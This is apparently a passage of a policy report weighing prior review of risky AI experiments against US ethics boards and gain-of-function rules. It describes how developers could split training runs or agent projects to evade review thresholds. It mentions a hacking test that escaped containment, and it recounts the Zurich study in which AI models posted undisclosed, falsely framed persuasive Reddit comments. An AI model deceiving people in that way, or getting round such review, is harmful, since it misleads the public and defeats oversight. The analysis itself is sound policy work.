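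This would save a lot of work. Suppose a company runs 1,000 experiments a year and a full review takes five people three days. Fully reviewing every experiment would take 15,000 working days. If researchers instead spent 15 minutes on a form for each experiment, one reviewer spent a day on each of 90, and the panel fully reviewed ten, the total would be about 270 days, or a little more than one person's working year.

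Under this scheme, the shorter emails would be exempt, and the small deceptive model would need only a certificate. The large training run, the first hacking test and the research agents would go to the panel. Once the panel had approved a test network, a single reviewer could approve repeat tests on it, unless the model or the network changed.

Researchers would often choose their own tier, and they might choose the wrong one because they want to start or because they are honestly mistaken, as engineers were about the network in September. The company could reduce this problem by having its computer systems check the form. If a job declared as having no internet access tried to open an outside connection, the system could block it and alert a reviewer. Auditors could also reclassify a random sample of exempt experiments each month to see how often researchers had got it wrong.

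Exemptions for a type of work need particular care. Pannu and colleagues describe an academic group that, for safety, left viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes humans, animals and plants) out of the training data for an open genetic model. Within a few weeks, other scientists had fine-tuned the model on such viruses. An exemption for "routine fine-tuning" would therefore have to exclude some kinds of data. President Biden's 2023 order set the reporting threshold for biological models at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold, because even small biological models could be dangerous.

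### Splitting a project

A company that wanted to avoid a 10^26 threshold could train a model in four stages of 3 × 10^25 operations each. Each stage would be below the threshold, but the total would be 1.2 × 10^26. SB 53 prevents this by counting later training toward the original run's total. But the company could also have one model write training examples for another, and whoever writes the rule has to decide whether the first model's computing power counts toward the second model's total.

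Governments have struggled in other fields to write rules that are hard to get around. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit", and the Soviet Union developed missiles that came down before completing a full orbit. In the late 1990s, buyers could get around the American limits on supercomputers by linking many smaller machines.

A company could also avoid the approval requirement by splitting a project with 300 agents into 30 projects with ten agents each, all sharing their results. Often this would happen without any intent to evade review, because companies divide large projects among teams anyway and each team would fill in its own form. Reviewers should therefore assess experiments as a group when they share a model, a network or a goal.

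A law could also state its purpose, so that a court could treat an obviously divided project as a single project. Revising the rule quickly helps too. After the United States restricted exports of AI chips to China in 2022, Nvidia sold modified chips there that complied with the limits, and the Commerce Department banned those a year later. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if companies redesigned a chip to get around the limits, she would control it "the very next day". Researchers would struggle to plan under a rule that changed that fast, which is a reason to let them ask for a ruling before they start.

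Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of this by covering companies instead of models, for example every developer that spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. Such a company could not escape the rules by making its models smaller. Spending is a good way to decide which companies must have a review system, but someone inside that system would still have to pick out the hacking test.

### Whether safety research should face the same gate

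AI safety researchers have a strong argument for an exemption. The hacking test is meant to find a danger before customers or criminals do, and if approval delays it by a month, the company may keep using the model without knowing what it can do. Anthropic's 14-day wait already exempts safety work.

But the July break-in began with safety testing, and the owners of a hacked server suffer the same damage whatever the researchers hoped to learn. An exemption for safety research would also tempt people to relabel their work. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may improve safety, but it also makes the product more useful.

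OpenAI's handling of its paused work in August seems a better model. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research into the new secure environments first, but held it to the same security standard as everything else. A company that requires approvals could likewise review safety experiments first and promise an answer within a day or two.

Under such a system, the experiment with the small deceptive model would need only a certificate. If the researchers repeated it on the company's strongest model and gave that model internet access, the experiment should go to the full panel, even though its purpose would be the same.

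## What ethics boards for human research have achieved and cost

American universities and hospitals have sorted research into tiers like these for decades. The United States has about 2,300 institutional review boards (IRBs), the committees that must approve much of its research on people before it begins. Hardly anyone has collected good evidence on what this kind of prior authorization achieves, even though it has been in use for half a century.

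### From Tuskegee to the Common Rule

The US system of ethics boards grew out of a scandal. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began following hundreds of Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, many of them with syphilis, to record how the disease developed. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but the researchers did not offer it to the men. The study ended only after the Associated Press exposed it in 1972. Congress passed the National Research Act two years later, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress.

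The Tuskegee study did receive some review. In 1969 the government asked a panel of medical experts, drawn from the same profession as the researchers, whether to end the study, and the panel advised continuing it.

The National Research Act of 1974 required institutions to set up a review board to get money from the federal health department for research on people. It also created a commission, whose 1979 Belmont Report named three principles. Respect for persons means that people decide for themselves whether to take part, with extra protection for those who can't choose freely, such as prisoners. Beneficence means keeping the harm low and the benefits high. Justice means not exposing people to the risks just because they are easy to recruit.

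In 1991 federal agencies adopted the Common Rule, a shared set of regulations that reflects these principles. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similar rules for trials of drugs and medical devices, regardless of who funds the trials. Federal law doesn't require board review for most other private research, so an AI company that pays volunteers to chat with a model may not need it.

### How a study gets permission

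A researcher first writes a protocol, a detailed plan of the study, and sends it to the board with the consent form that participants will sign. Some studies, such as anonymous surveys, are exempt. Federal guidance says that someone other than the researcher should decide whether a study is exempt, which removes the researcher's temptation to pick the easiest tier of review.

If a study isn't exempt but poses no more than minimal risk, roughly the risk of daily life or a routine medical examination, one experienced board member can often approve it alone through expedited review. Riskier studies go to the full board, which has at least five members, including a nonscientist and a person from outside the institution. A majority must attend the meeting, and members can't review a study in which they have a conflict of interest.

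An ethics board can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it. The head of a university can stop a study the board has approved but cannot overrule a refusal. OpenAI's leadership, by contrast, can reject the recommendations of the company's Safety Advisory Group.

The board keeps some control after the study begins. It reviews riskier studies again at least once a year, and it can suspend or end a study. Researchers must report unexpected problems and get the board's agreement before they change the plan, unless the change is needed to protect participants from immediate danger. A revision of the Common Rule, fully in force since 2020, widened the exemptions and dropped the yearly review for many low-risk studies, partly to free the boards from work that did not protect participants.

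Two federal bodies oversee the boards. The FDA inspects those that review drug and device trials, and the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) covers research funded by the Department of Health and Human Services. OHRP can suspend federally funded research at an entire institution, and has done so.

### Two deaths in approved studies

In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old who controlled a rare liver disorder with diet and drugs, joined a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He died four days after doctors injected him with a modified virus. The university's ethics board had approved the trial, and federal reviewers had also examined it. Investigators later found that the researchers had not properly reported serious side effects in earlier participants, and that the consent form did not mention monkeys that had died after similar treatment.

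The lead researcher also held a financial interest in a company that stood to gain from the trial. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants faster scientific research, notes that the university depended on the same company for research funding and had waived parts of its conflict-of-interest policy. Most of the people overseeing the trial were members of the university's faculty.

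Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old laboratory technician, volunteered for an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University in 2001. She inhaled a drug called hexamethonium, which damaged her lungs, and she died about a month later. The researcher had searched for known dangers but missed reports from the 1950s that linked the drug to lung damage, and the university's ethics board did not find them either. An earlier volunteer had developed a cough, but the team continued the study without telling the board.

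OHRP then found that the Hopkins board had not discussed most new studies individually at its meetings. It suspended nearly all federally funded research on people at the university, about 2,400 studies, and let work resume within days once Hopkins agreed to a corrective plan. Hopkins added boards so that each could give studies more time.

In both cases, the board lacked information that existed before the volunteer took part and might have saved them. Boards mostly work from what researchers tell them. Someone reviewing an AI experiment would likewise be relying on the researchers' word that a practice network was sealed.

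The reforms that followed came from investigations after the deaths, a form of retrospective review. The government had created OHRP in June 2000 to replace a less prominent office, and between 1998 and 2002 the government suspended or restricted research at eight major institutions. Universities feared losing their funding and hired full-time staff to make sure the boards followed the rules. According to IFP, federal inspectors looked largely at whether the boards had documented every step, so the universities became very good at keeping records. FDA inspections between 2010 and 2021 led to formal warnings or restrictions for some boards, and GAO found that the most common violations in these cases were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures.

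### Evidence that the boards protect people

A 2011 systematic review by Lura Abbott and Christine Grady found 43 empirical studies of American ethics boards. The studies showed that boards differed in how they read the regulations, how long reviews took and what they decided, but none evaluated whether the boards were effective.

GAO reported in 2023 that two federal agencies, OHRP and the FDA, had not assessed how well the boards protect people, although official bodies had been recommending it since 1998. This is hard to assess, partly because nobody has a validated measure and partly because researchers, sponsors and hospitals also protect people, so it is difficult to tell whether the board or one of the others prevented an injury.

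Inspections might reveal which boards are careless, but they are rare. OHRP averaged seven a year between 2010 and 2021, while more than 1,600 organizations ran boards that reviewed research the health department supported. At that rate, an organization could expect an inspection about once every 230 years. In about half of its routine inspections, OHRP found that the board had broken a rule.

Little has improved since. GAO closed its recommendation because the health department had asked experts how to measure the boards' effectiveness, even though the department adopted no new method. By December 2025, OHRP was reporting that staff cuts had slowed its work on better data and inspections. The FDA has calculated that it would have to triple its inspections to visit every board once in five years.

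Researchers who watched boards at work found them concentrating on paperwork. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* reports that Charles Lidz and colleagues documented 104 reviews by 20 panels at ten large medical institutions, and that the panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases. Half the reviews did not compare the study's risks with its benefits. About a fifth of the reviews of studies with more than minimal risk did not address ways to reduce it. A panel may have thought about these things without saying so, but comparing risks with benefits is a large part of a board's job.

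*Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), testimony to Congress, describes how investigators from the US Government Accountability Office tested ethics boards with a fake proposal. They invented a medical device for use after surgery on women, along with a company and a doctor, and sent the plan to three commercial boards chosen for their light paperwork. Two boards raised so many questions that the investigators gave up on them. A member of one of the two called the plan the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

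The third board voted unanimously to approve the device, which it considered "probably very safe". The investigators had told the board that the FDA had cleared the device, and the board did not check. A search of the FDA's public database would have found no record of the device. According to The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO*, the investigators had modeled their invention on a real product that the FDA had withdrawn from the market.

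In a statement carried by Applied Clinical Trials, the board, Coast IRB, complained that GAO had used forged credentials and said that no patient in a trial it reviewed had ever suffered serious physical harm. The board later closed. The test covered only three boards, all picked because they were easy to apply to, so it can't be used to estimate how common bad review is. But it shows that an applicant who can choose a reviewer and is willing to lie may find one who approves the study. Anthropic's suggestion of assigning evaluators to AI companies at random would keep companies from choosing their reviewers, but they could still lie to the ones they were assigned.

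Defenders of the boards reply that prevented abuses leave no record. A doctor who knows that a committee will read the plan may never propose withholding a treatment, and if a board persuades a researcher to lower a dose, nobody can identify the patient who would have died. The history of medicine offers some support for this. In 1966 the anesthesiologist Henry Beecher described 22 ethically doubtful studies, many from leading hospitals and journals. In one, doctors injected live cancer cells into hospital patients without telling them what the cells were. A major American hospital would be very unlikely to allow that now.

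Boards probably deserve some of the credit, but the law on consent, the policies of journals and the attitudes of doctors changed over the same years. The small amount of direct evidence includes a study of ethics committees' decision letters, mentioned by the philosopher David Hunter. The letters suggest that most of the harms the committees prevented were fairly minor. Missing records can also hide the boards' drawbacks, because a useful study that a researcher never proposed for fear of the paperwork leaves no trace.

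### Delay and inconsistency

The burdens of review are easier to document than the benefits, at least for single studies. Lee Green and colleagues (2006) reported seeking approval for one observational study at 43 Department of Veterans Affairs clinics. They had designed the study to qualify for expedited review, but only ten sites granted it. Thirty-one insisted on full review, one exempted the study, and one refused it as too risky.

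Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286. The team spent about 4,680 staff hours on the process, more than two years of work for one person. About three-quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, mostly for changes to the wording of the consent form. Only 12% of sites asked for any change to what the researchers would do.

The same plan can't have been both exempt and too dangerous to allow, so some of these boards were wrong, though it is less obvious which. Hunter describes a similar dispute about an international study that ran into trouble only in New Zealand, where the committee was either overzealous or the only one to notice the risks.

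One study of 43 sites doesn't establish how much the whole system burdens research. *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards* concluded that the burden was real but that the evidence was too limited to estimate its size. The exception was research at several sites, where repeated review by local boards was likely to be burdensome.

The government has since partly addressed that problem by requiring a single board for most federally funded studies at more than one institution. In a large flu vaccine trial, sites that relied on a central board got approval in 81 days on average, compared with 121 for the others, according to IFP. A risky AI experiment usually takes place inside one company, so duplicate review would mostly become a problem if several governments, for example California, the United States and the European Union, each wanted to approve the same test.

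Some delays occur even with a single board. IFP describes a rare-disease study that used only stored samples but took two and a half years to get through one university's process. The university made the researchers work through an employee who wrote the applications, and the first draft alone took six months. An independent board later looked at an anonymous version of the plan and thought the study would almost certainly have been exempt, with a decision taking about a week and costing $1,105.

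The best-known case of review getting in the way of safety comes from Michigan. In 2004, intensive care units across the state began using a short checklist for inserting catheters into large veins. It listed simple steps such as washing hands and cleaning the patient's skin. Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins and his colleagues reported in 2006 that the median rate of bloodstream infections had fallen from 2.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to zero within three months.

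The Hopkins board had treated the project as exempt. After a complaint, OHRP decided in 2007 that the project was research on human subjects and had needed proper review and consent. The researchers stopped collecting data, so hospitals could still use the checklist but the researchers could not study how well it worked. After a public outcry, OHRP let the project resume in early 2008 and said that it would probably have qualified for expedited review without individual consent. OHRP had required review because the project was research, regardless of how little danger there was in asking doctors to wash their hands.

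In 2011, Simon Whitney and Carl Schneider tried to count the deaths that such delays caused. They used the example of ISIS-2, an international trial in the 1980s which found that aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug worked extremely well for heart attacks. British hospitals enrolled about 6,000 patients and American ones about 400. Whitney and Schneider attributed the difference to the long consent form that American patients had to sign. If American hospitals had enrolled as many patients as British ones, the trial would have finished about eight months sooner.

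Hunter (2015), in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, sets out their calculation:

lives lost = eligible patients per month × reduction in the death rate × months of delay × increase in the share of patients treated

Multiplying 19,633 American patients a month by eight months, a 5.6-percentage-point fall in the death rate and a 75-percentage-point increase in use gives about 6,600 deaths. Whitney and Schneider's own figure was 6,538, presumably because they used less rounded numbers.

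Hunter has several objections. The delay came mainly from asking patients for informed consent, which doctors ought to do whether or not a board requires it. ISIS-2 was also an unusually successful trial, and delaying a trial of a drug that doesn't work causes no deaths. Researchers also do other work while they wait for an answer, so the total amount of research may hardly change.

The first two objections are strong, so nobody should multiply 6,538 by the number of trials. The third seems only partly right. Researchers may do useful work on other projects while they wait, but that doesn't help someone who has a heart attack before the delayed trial is finished. Hunter accepts that some delays may lead to deaths and wants committees to cut delays that don't improve their decisions. In New South Wales, applications spent an average of 77 days in review in 2012, including 32 days back with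 the researchers, who were presumably making changes.

### An AI experiment that went ahead against advice

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested how persuasive AI models were by having them argue with people on Change My View, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. The researchers' accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that a model had written them. Some comments claimed to come from a rape victim or a trauma counselor. For some replies, another model first guessed the user's age, sex and politics from earlier posts. The researchers falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent.

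A faculty ethics committee reviewed the experiment in 2024, before it began, and called it exceptionally challenging. The committee told the researchers to justify their approach better, to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, which on this forum included a ban on undisclosed AI comments. But the committee's opinion was only advisory, and the researchers went ahead without following it. The forum's moderators also said the team had switched from arguments based on general values to personalized ones without consulting the committee again.

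The moderators learned of the experiment only after it was over. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish its results. The university also said its committee would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

The Zurich committee correctly identified the main problems, unlike the boards that reviewed the Gelsinger and Roche studies. But it could not stop the study, as an American board or one of China's ethics committees could have. An AI company with an advisory panel for risky tests could likewise receive an accurate warning and run the test anyway. Even a binding decision would not have solved the problem of the researchers changing their plan, unless they had to return to the committee first.

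### Participants and bystanders

An ordinary review board would never see the hacking test, because a model attacking practice machines involves no human subjects. The people at risk are bystanders, such as the patients of a hospital whose records the model might wipe. They haven't signed a consent form, don't know the test is happening and can't withdraw from it.

Most of the changes that ethics boards ask for concern the consent form, which an AI experiment without human subjects would not have. The Common Rule also tells boards not to count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks. A committee for AI experiments would have to consider those effects if, for example, researchers were training a model to design pathogens. Its main questions would be whether the containment would hold and who would be harmed if it failed.

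The case for some kind of prior review is stronger for AI experiments that put bystanders at risk than for many studies on people, because the bystanders can't consent. A healthy adult can accept a small risk for the sake of science, but a company can't fairly accept one for a hospital's patients. Even so, a committee modeled on an institutional review board (IRB) wouldn't necessarily judge the risk well.

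Most ethics boards belong to universities, so the people reviewing a study may work for the institution that will profit from it. Independent boards, which sponsors pay for each review, handled 48% of research on certain new drugs in 2021, up from 25% in 2012. IFP argues that independent boards are faster, see more studies of the same kind and are less affected by university politics. Some policymakers worry that being paid per review will make these boards want to please sponsors.

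The inspection data slightly support that worry. The FDA found violations serious enough for official action in 7% of its inspections of independent boards, compared with 4% of inspections overall. However, these inspections check whether a board follows the rules, and a board that follows them may still approve a dangerous trial. An AI company's own committee would have the same conflict of interest as a university's board, and an outside evaluator hired by the company would have the same conflict as a commercial board.

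An auditor could test a new review system for AI experiments without waiting 50 years to learn whether it works. GAO lists mock protocols among the ways to measure a board's effectiveness. Similarly, the auditor could send AI reviewers a few invented applications each year, some with a hidden flaw, such as a "sealed" network with one open connection. The auditor would record how many flaws the reviewers caught, how many safe experiments they delayed and how long they took to answer.

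## How approval of gain-of-function research has worked

Risky AI experiments can themselves endanger bystanders, as experiments on a virus can if it escapes from the laboratory. The rules for dangerous pathogens are therefore a closer comparison for AI experiments than ethics boards are.

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger traits. Much of it is harmless, such as altering bacteria to produce a medicine. The dispute is about a small group of experiments that could make a pathogen deadlier or help it spread, and so might start a pandemic. Scientists do these experiments mainly to learn which natural viruses are close to becoming a threat to people. Since 2011 the US government has changed its policy several times on which of them need approval and who gives it.

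### Asilomar and the rules that loosened

In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to hold off on some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Nobody knew whether a common gut bacterium carrying foreign genes might spread disease. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume if researchers matched containment to the estimated risk, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait.

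The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research in 1976. The first version banned several kinds of experiment and imposed strict conditions on many others. Researchers then tested some of the feared dangers and found that the weakened bacteria they used survived poorly outside the laboratory. NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, and within a few years it had exempted most experiments or left them to local committees.

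Those committees must still approve the containment before such work begins at any institution that gets NIH money for it. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace the guidelines with a policy that would cover all biohazards and remove unnecessary administrative requirements for low-risk research.

Asilomar is probably the best precedent for starting with strict rules, because the rules loosened once there was evidence. But a weakened strain of bacterium changes little from year to year, so a test from 1977 was still informative in 1980, whereas a containment test on last year's AI model is much weaker evidence about this year's.

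### From bird flu to a funding pause

In 2011 two research teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, announced that they had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, a common stand-in for people in flu research. H5N1 rarely infects humans, but about half of the people known to have caught it have died. NIH had helped pay for both projects. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government, examined the danger only when the papers were ready for publication, after the viruses had been made.

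Flu researchers voluntarily stopped this kind of work until early 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. Meanwhile, the government wrote rules for "dual use" research, which has a legitimate purpose but could also help someone do harm. The rules required researchers to say whether their work with listed pathogens might qualify. Their institution then assessed the risk, and the agency funding the work approved a plan to reduce it.

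In 2014, government scientists mistakenly sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory, and others found forgotten vials of smallpox in a cold room. These accidents at federal laboratories caused alarm, though neither involved gain-of-function research. That October, the White House paused federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. NIH found 21 projects that included such experiments, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023).

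After a closer look, NIH made exceptions for ten of the 21 stopped projects, five on flu and five on MERS, and let them continue.

### Four projects in seven years

The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, began reviewing projects one at a time. NIH or another agency in the department had to flag for review any proposal it wanted to fund that was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. This meant a pathogen that was likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent, and that someone had altered to increase either property. The definition left out natural pathogens, however dangerous, and the policy also exempted disease surveillance and vaccine development.

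A group of experts from across the department then reviewed the proposal. They asked, among other things, whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the laboratory could cope with an accident. Their recommendation was not binding, so the agency that wanted to fund the research made the final decision.

The group reviewed only four projects, according to *Research Reviews*, a page from ASPR, the department's preparedness office. Two were flu projects, funded by NIH in 2013, that had lost their gain-of-function money in the pause. The group approved both with changes, after finding no safer method that would work as well. NIH released the money in 2019, more than four years after the pause began.

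The other two projects were referred in 2019 and 2024, and the group found their pathogen-enhancing parts unacceptable as proposed. NIH funded the rest of the 2019 project and none of the 2024 project. GAO gives a different account of the 2019 project. It says the group would have accepted the project with extra precautions, and NIH funded it after the researchers replaced the risky methods with others.

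No project therefore passed the review unchanged, whereas the ethics boards in the study of 43 veterans' clinics mostly asked for new wording on consent forms.

But four is very few compared with the roughly 200 to 300 projects and proposals involving pathogens on the dual-use list that NIH supported each year, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). Most of them would not have qualified for the full review, because studying a dangerous pathogen does not necessarily involve enhancing it. But the group may not have seen some projects that did qualify.

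GAO could not rule this out. The group could review only what an agency sent it, and the department had never explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant. One expert told GAO that some people might read it as "more likely than not" and others as "certain." NIH officials said the criteria were clear, but the NIH institute that funded most of this research had written its own guidance advising staff to refer doubtful cases.

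NSABB's draft report warned that a definition requiring a pathogen to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent could lead officials to overlook some dangerous research, according to the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*. The virus behind COVID-19 killed millions of people because it infected so many, although it killed only a small share of those it infected. A reviewer in 2018 could have concluded that a virus like that was not virulent enough to meet the definition.

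GAO also criticized the secrecy of the process, because the department would not publish the reviewers' qualifications or explain how they applied their criteria. Officials said that staff had received threats over gain-of-function research, which is a good reason to withhold reviewers' names but a weaker one to withhold their expertise. By December 2025 the department still had not carried out GAO's 2023 recommendations on these points. This was unusual, since federal agencies had carried out 49 of the 58 recommendations GAO had made about the safety of pathogen research over the previous decade.

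### The EcoHealth grant

The best-known argument about a missed referral concerns EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studied how viruses pass from animals to people. In 2014 NIH gave it a grant to study bat coronaviruses, and EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

In 2016 NIH staff asked EcoHealth whether some of its planned experiments fell under the funding pause. EcoHealth said they did not, partly because nobody had shown that the bat viruses it planned to modify could infect people. NIH accepted this but, at EcoHealth's suggestion, required the researchers to stop and tell NIH if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. After the 2017 framework took effect, NIH decided that the project didn't fall under that either, so the department's experts never reviewed it.

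EcoHealth's fifth annual report was due in September 2019, but NIH didn't receive it until August 2021. The report described an experiment in which mice infected with a modified virus became sicker than mice infected with the original. NIH told Congress that EcoHealth should have reported the result immediately. EcoHealth replied that it had included the data in its previous report, in April 2018, and that nobody at NIH had objected. If so, NIH had the information for more than three years before it complained.

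In a January 2023 audit of the grant, the department's inspector general found that NIH had given EcoHealth little guidance on how to follow the special condition and had been slow to pursue the missing report. GAO also criticized the government's oversight of this research in a separate report that month (Fera 2023, *GAO Finds Gaps in Framework for Pathogen Research*). Two years later the department barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years.

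NIH has said that the viruses in these experiments were too different from the COVID-19 virus to have become it, so the case is poor evidence about how the pandemic began. It does show how much the review system relied on the organization that wanted to do the research. That organization supplied the argument for exempting the research, the safety condition, and the only information about whether it had kept to the condition.

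### Three changes of policy in 26 months

In May 2024 the Biden administration announced a single policy to replace both the dual-use rules and the 2017 framework. Its first category covered dual-use research on a longer list of pathogens and toxins than before, and required review by the researchers' institution and the funding agency. Its second category covered work that could make a pathogen more capable of causing a pandemic, and required department-level review in addition to these reviews. Under the policy, a result was "reasonably anticipated" if relevant experts would expect it with more than a trivial likelihood, even if they were not confident of it.

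This policy would have sent more studies to review, but fewer than an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists, according to UNMC's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*. It still largely excluded privately funded research, as the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) explains.

The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. It also required agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime and to report any exceptions to the White House science office. Two days later, NIH announced that it would not consider new grants for such work, according to Reason (2025).

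On July 20, 2026, more than ten months late, the White House approved the replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. It drops the older lists and covers research on any biological agent if the research could produce one of seven results and seriously harm society. The results include making an agent more harmful, helping it spread, changing which species it can infect and bringing back an extinct agent. The federal government is not allowed to fund a project that aims at such a result or has a substantial risk of producing one.

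Suppose a university scientist wants federal money to study how a flu virus adapts to new animals. The scientist must state in writing whether the project might fall under the policy. If it might, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the university write an analysis of the project's risks and benefits. The funding agency sends a fuller version to a new independent review body, which should answer within 90 days, or 30 in an emergency. The body mainly checks that the project is not in the banned category. The 2017 group could approve a very dangerous experiment if it thought the benefits were large enough. The new body has much less room to do so, although it may consider whether a project would help develop a vaccine or treatment.

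A scientist whose work unexpectedly appears to be restricted must stop and report it within 24 hours. The penalties are also harsher. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

| Policy | What triggered review or a halt | Who decided | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Experiments expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | The White House, with exceptions from NIH | Other pathogens; work without federal money |
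| 2017 framework | Work "reasonably anticipated" to involve an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen | The funding agency, after nonbinding advice | Natural pathogens, surveillance and vaccine development; work without the health department's money |
| 2024 policy | Certain experiments with listed agents, or work that could increase a pathogen's pandemic potential | The institution and the funding agency, plus a departmental review for the second group | Most privately funded work |
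| 2025 order | "Dangerous gain-of-function research" | Agency heads, who reported exceptions to the White House | Privately funded work |
| 2026 policy | Work with any agent that could have one of seven results and seriously harm society | The funding agency, after a recommendation from an independent body; the most dangerous work is banned | Most purely computational work; institutions without federal money |

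The new policy could not operate immediately because the government still had to set up the review body and write detailed guidance, which agencies had until mid-November to issue. The projects NIH has identified as potentially dangerous stay paused until it has its own requirements in place, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

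### Too much oversight or too little

About half of the 40 projects that the government paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Critics cited in the article pointed out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. The government also stopped some antibody research that had no direct connection to a pathogen.

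Many microbiologists think the 2026 policy will make this worse. ASM (2026), the professional society for microbiologists, said that shutting down such broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that he would prefer to spend money on safer facilities and better training (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks the policy is meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious disease, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

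Other scientists complain that for years the government reviewed hardly any of this research. The molecular biologist Richard Ebright told a Senate hearing in 2022 that NIH had failed to refer most of the projects that should have gone to the 2017 review group, including EcoHealth's. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, cautiously welcomed the 2025 order, but he thinks the ways officials could apply the 2026 policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive".

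The two complaints mostly concern different periods, and both seem largely right. Between 2017 and 2024, a serious review existed, but very few projects reached it. Since 2025, officials have stopped much work that had little to do with pandemics.

It is much harder to say whether the research is worth its risks. GAO asked eight experts, and seven said that gain-of-function research of concern had advanced scientific knowledge. The experts split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. None of the publications GAO reviewed identified an outbreak that had definitely come from such research, but one of the experts believed "beyond a reasonable doubt" that it had caused the COVID-19 pandemic. Specialists thus disagree about both the benefits and the risks that a reviewer must weigh, and someone reviewing the first hacking test on a new AI model would have even less history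 to rely on.

### Private money

All five policies work mainly by attaching conditions to federal money. In 2022 Boston University faced criticism over a study of a hybrid coronavirus. NIH officials said they had first learned about the study from news reports. The university said it had not needed NIH's clearance because it had paid for the experiments itself. It did have permission from Boston's public health commission, which regulates high-security laboratories in the city whoever funds them.

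The 2026 policy extends a little further into private research. An institution that takes any federal money for life sciences must check all of its research in the field and report potentially dangerous private projects once a year. Institutions without such money are only "strongly encouraged" to do the same. The White House acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take a new law.

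This weakness would matter far more for AI, because frontier developers pay for their experiments with investors' and customers' money. The government could make safety reviews a condition of its contracts with them, but a company could avoid the reviews by giving up the contracts. Prior authorization for the hacking test would need a law that applied regardless of funding.

Under the Federal Select Agent Program, the law requires anyone who wants to keep certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, including private laboratories, to register and accept inspections. Some experiments also need federal approval first. The law covers only agents on a list, and officials told GAO that adding the COVID-19 virus during the pandemic would have burdened the clinics and laboratories that were testing and treating patients. A similar law for AI would face the same problem if it covered everyone who held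 a copy of a powerful open model, since most of them would be doing nothing dangerous.

The 2026 policy largely leaves out work done on computers. Scientists may use AI to design a new pathogen, unless the research involves a foreign country or organization that the government considers a concern. The policy applies once they propose to make the pathogen in a laboratory. That is a reasonable time to review laboratory work, but it does not prevent theft or misuse of the design.

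### Who refers the project

Under each system of project review, someone who wanted the experiment to go ahead was the first to decide whether it was risky. Researchers described their own work, and NIH staff then decided whether to refer projects that NIH already wanted to fund. AI researchers who choose their own tier of review would have the same conflict of interest.

The 2026 policy tries to deal with this through audits. Each year, the independent body may check up to a quarter of the cases in which a scientist said the policy did not apply. If it checked a full quarter, a scientist who wrongly made that claim once a year for five years would have about a 76% chance of having at least one of the claims checked (1 − 0.75⁵). A check may still miss the problem, but the threat of losing five years of funding should make scientists more careful. Auditing could work better at an AI company,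 because its computers can record what a model did, while an inspector in a biology laboratory often has to rely on the scientists' notes.

The Risky Research Review Act, which Senator Rand Paul introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would move the decision from the funding agencies to an independent board in the executive branch. Agencies could not fund high-risk life sciences research without the board's approval. This would address the complaint that reviewers' advice is nonbinding, but the board would still depend on someone to identify the high-risk projects. Like the other policies, the bill mainly covers federally funded research.

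### Vague rules and sweeping pauses

People seem to interpret vague rules to suit their incentives. The 2017 framework and the 2025 order both relied on vague terms but had opposite results. The agencies applying the 2017 framework wanted to fund the research, and they referred very few projects for review. In 2025, officials were under White House orders to stop dangerous work, and they paused projects on tuberculosis.

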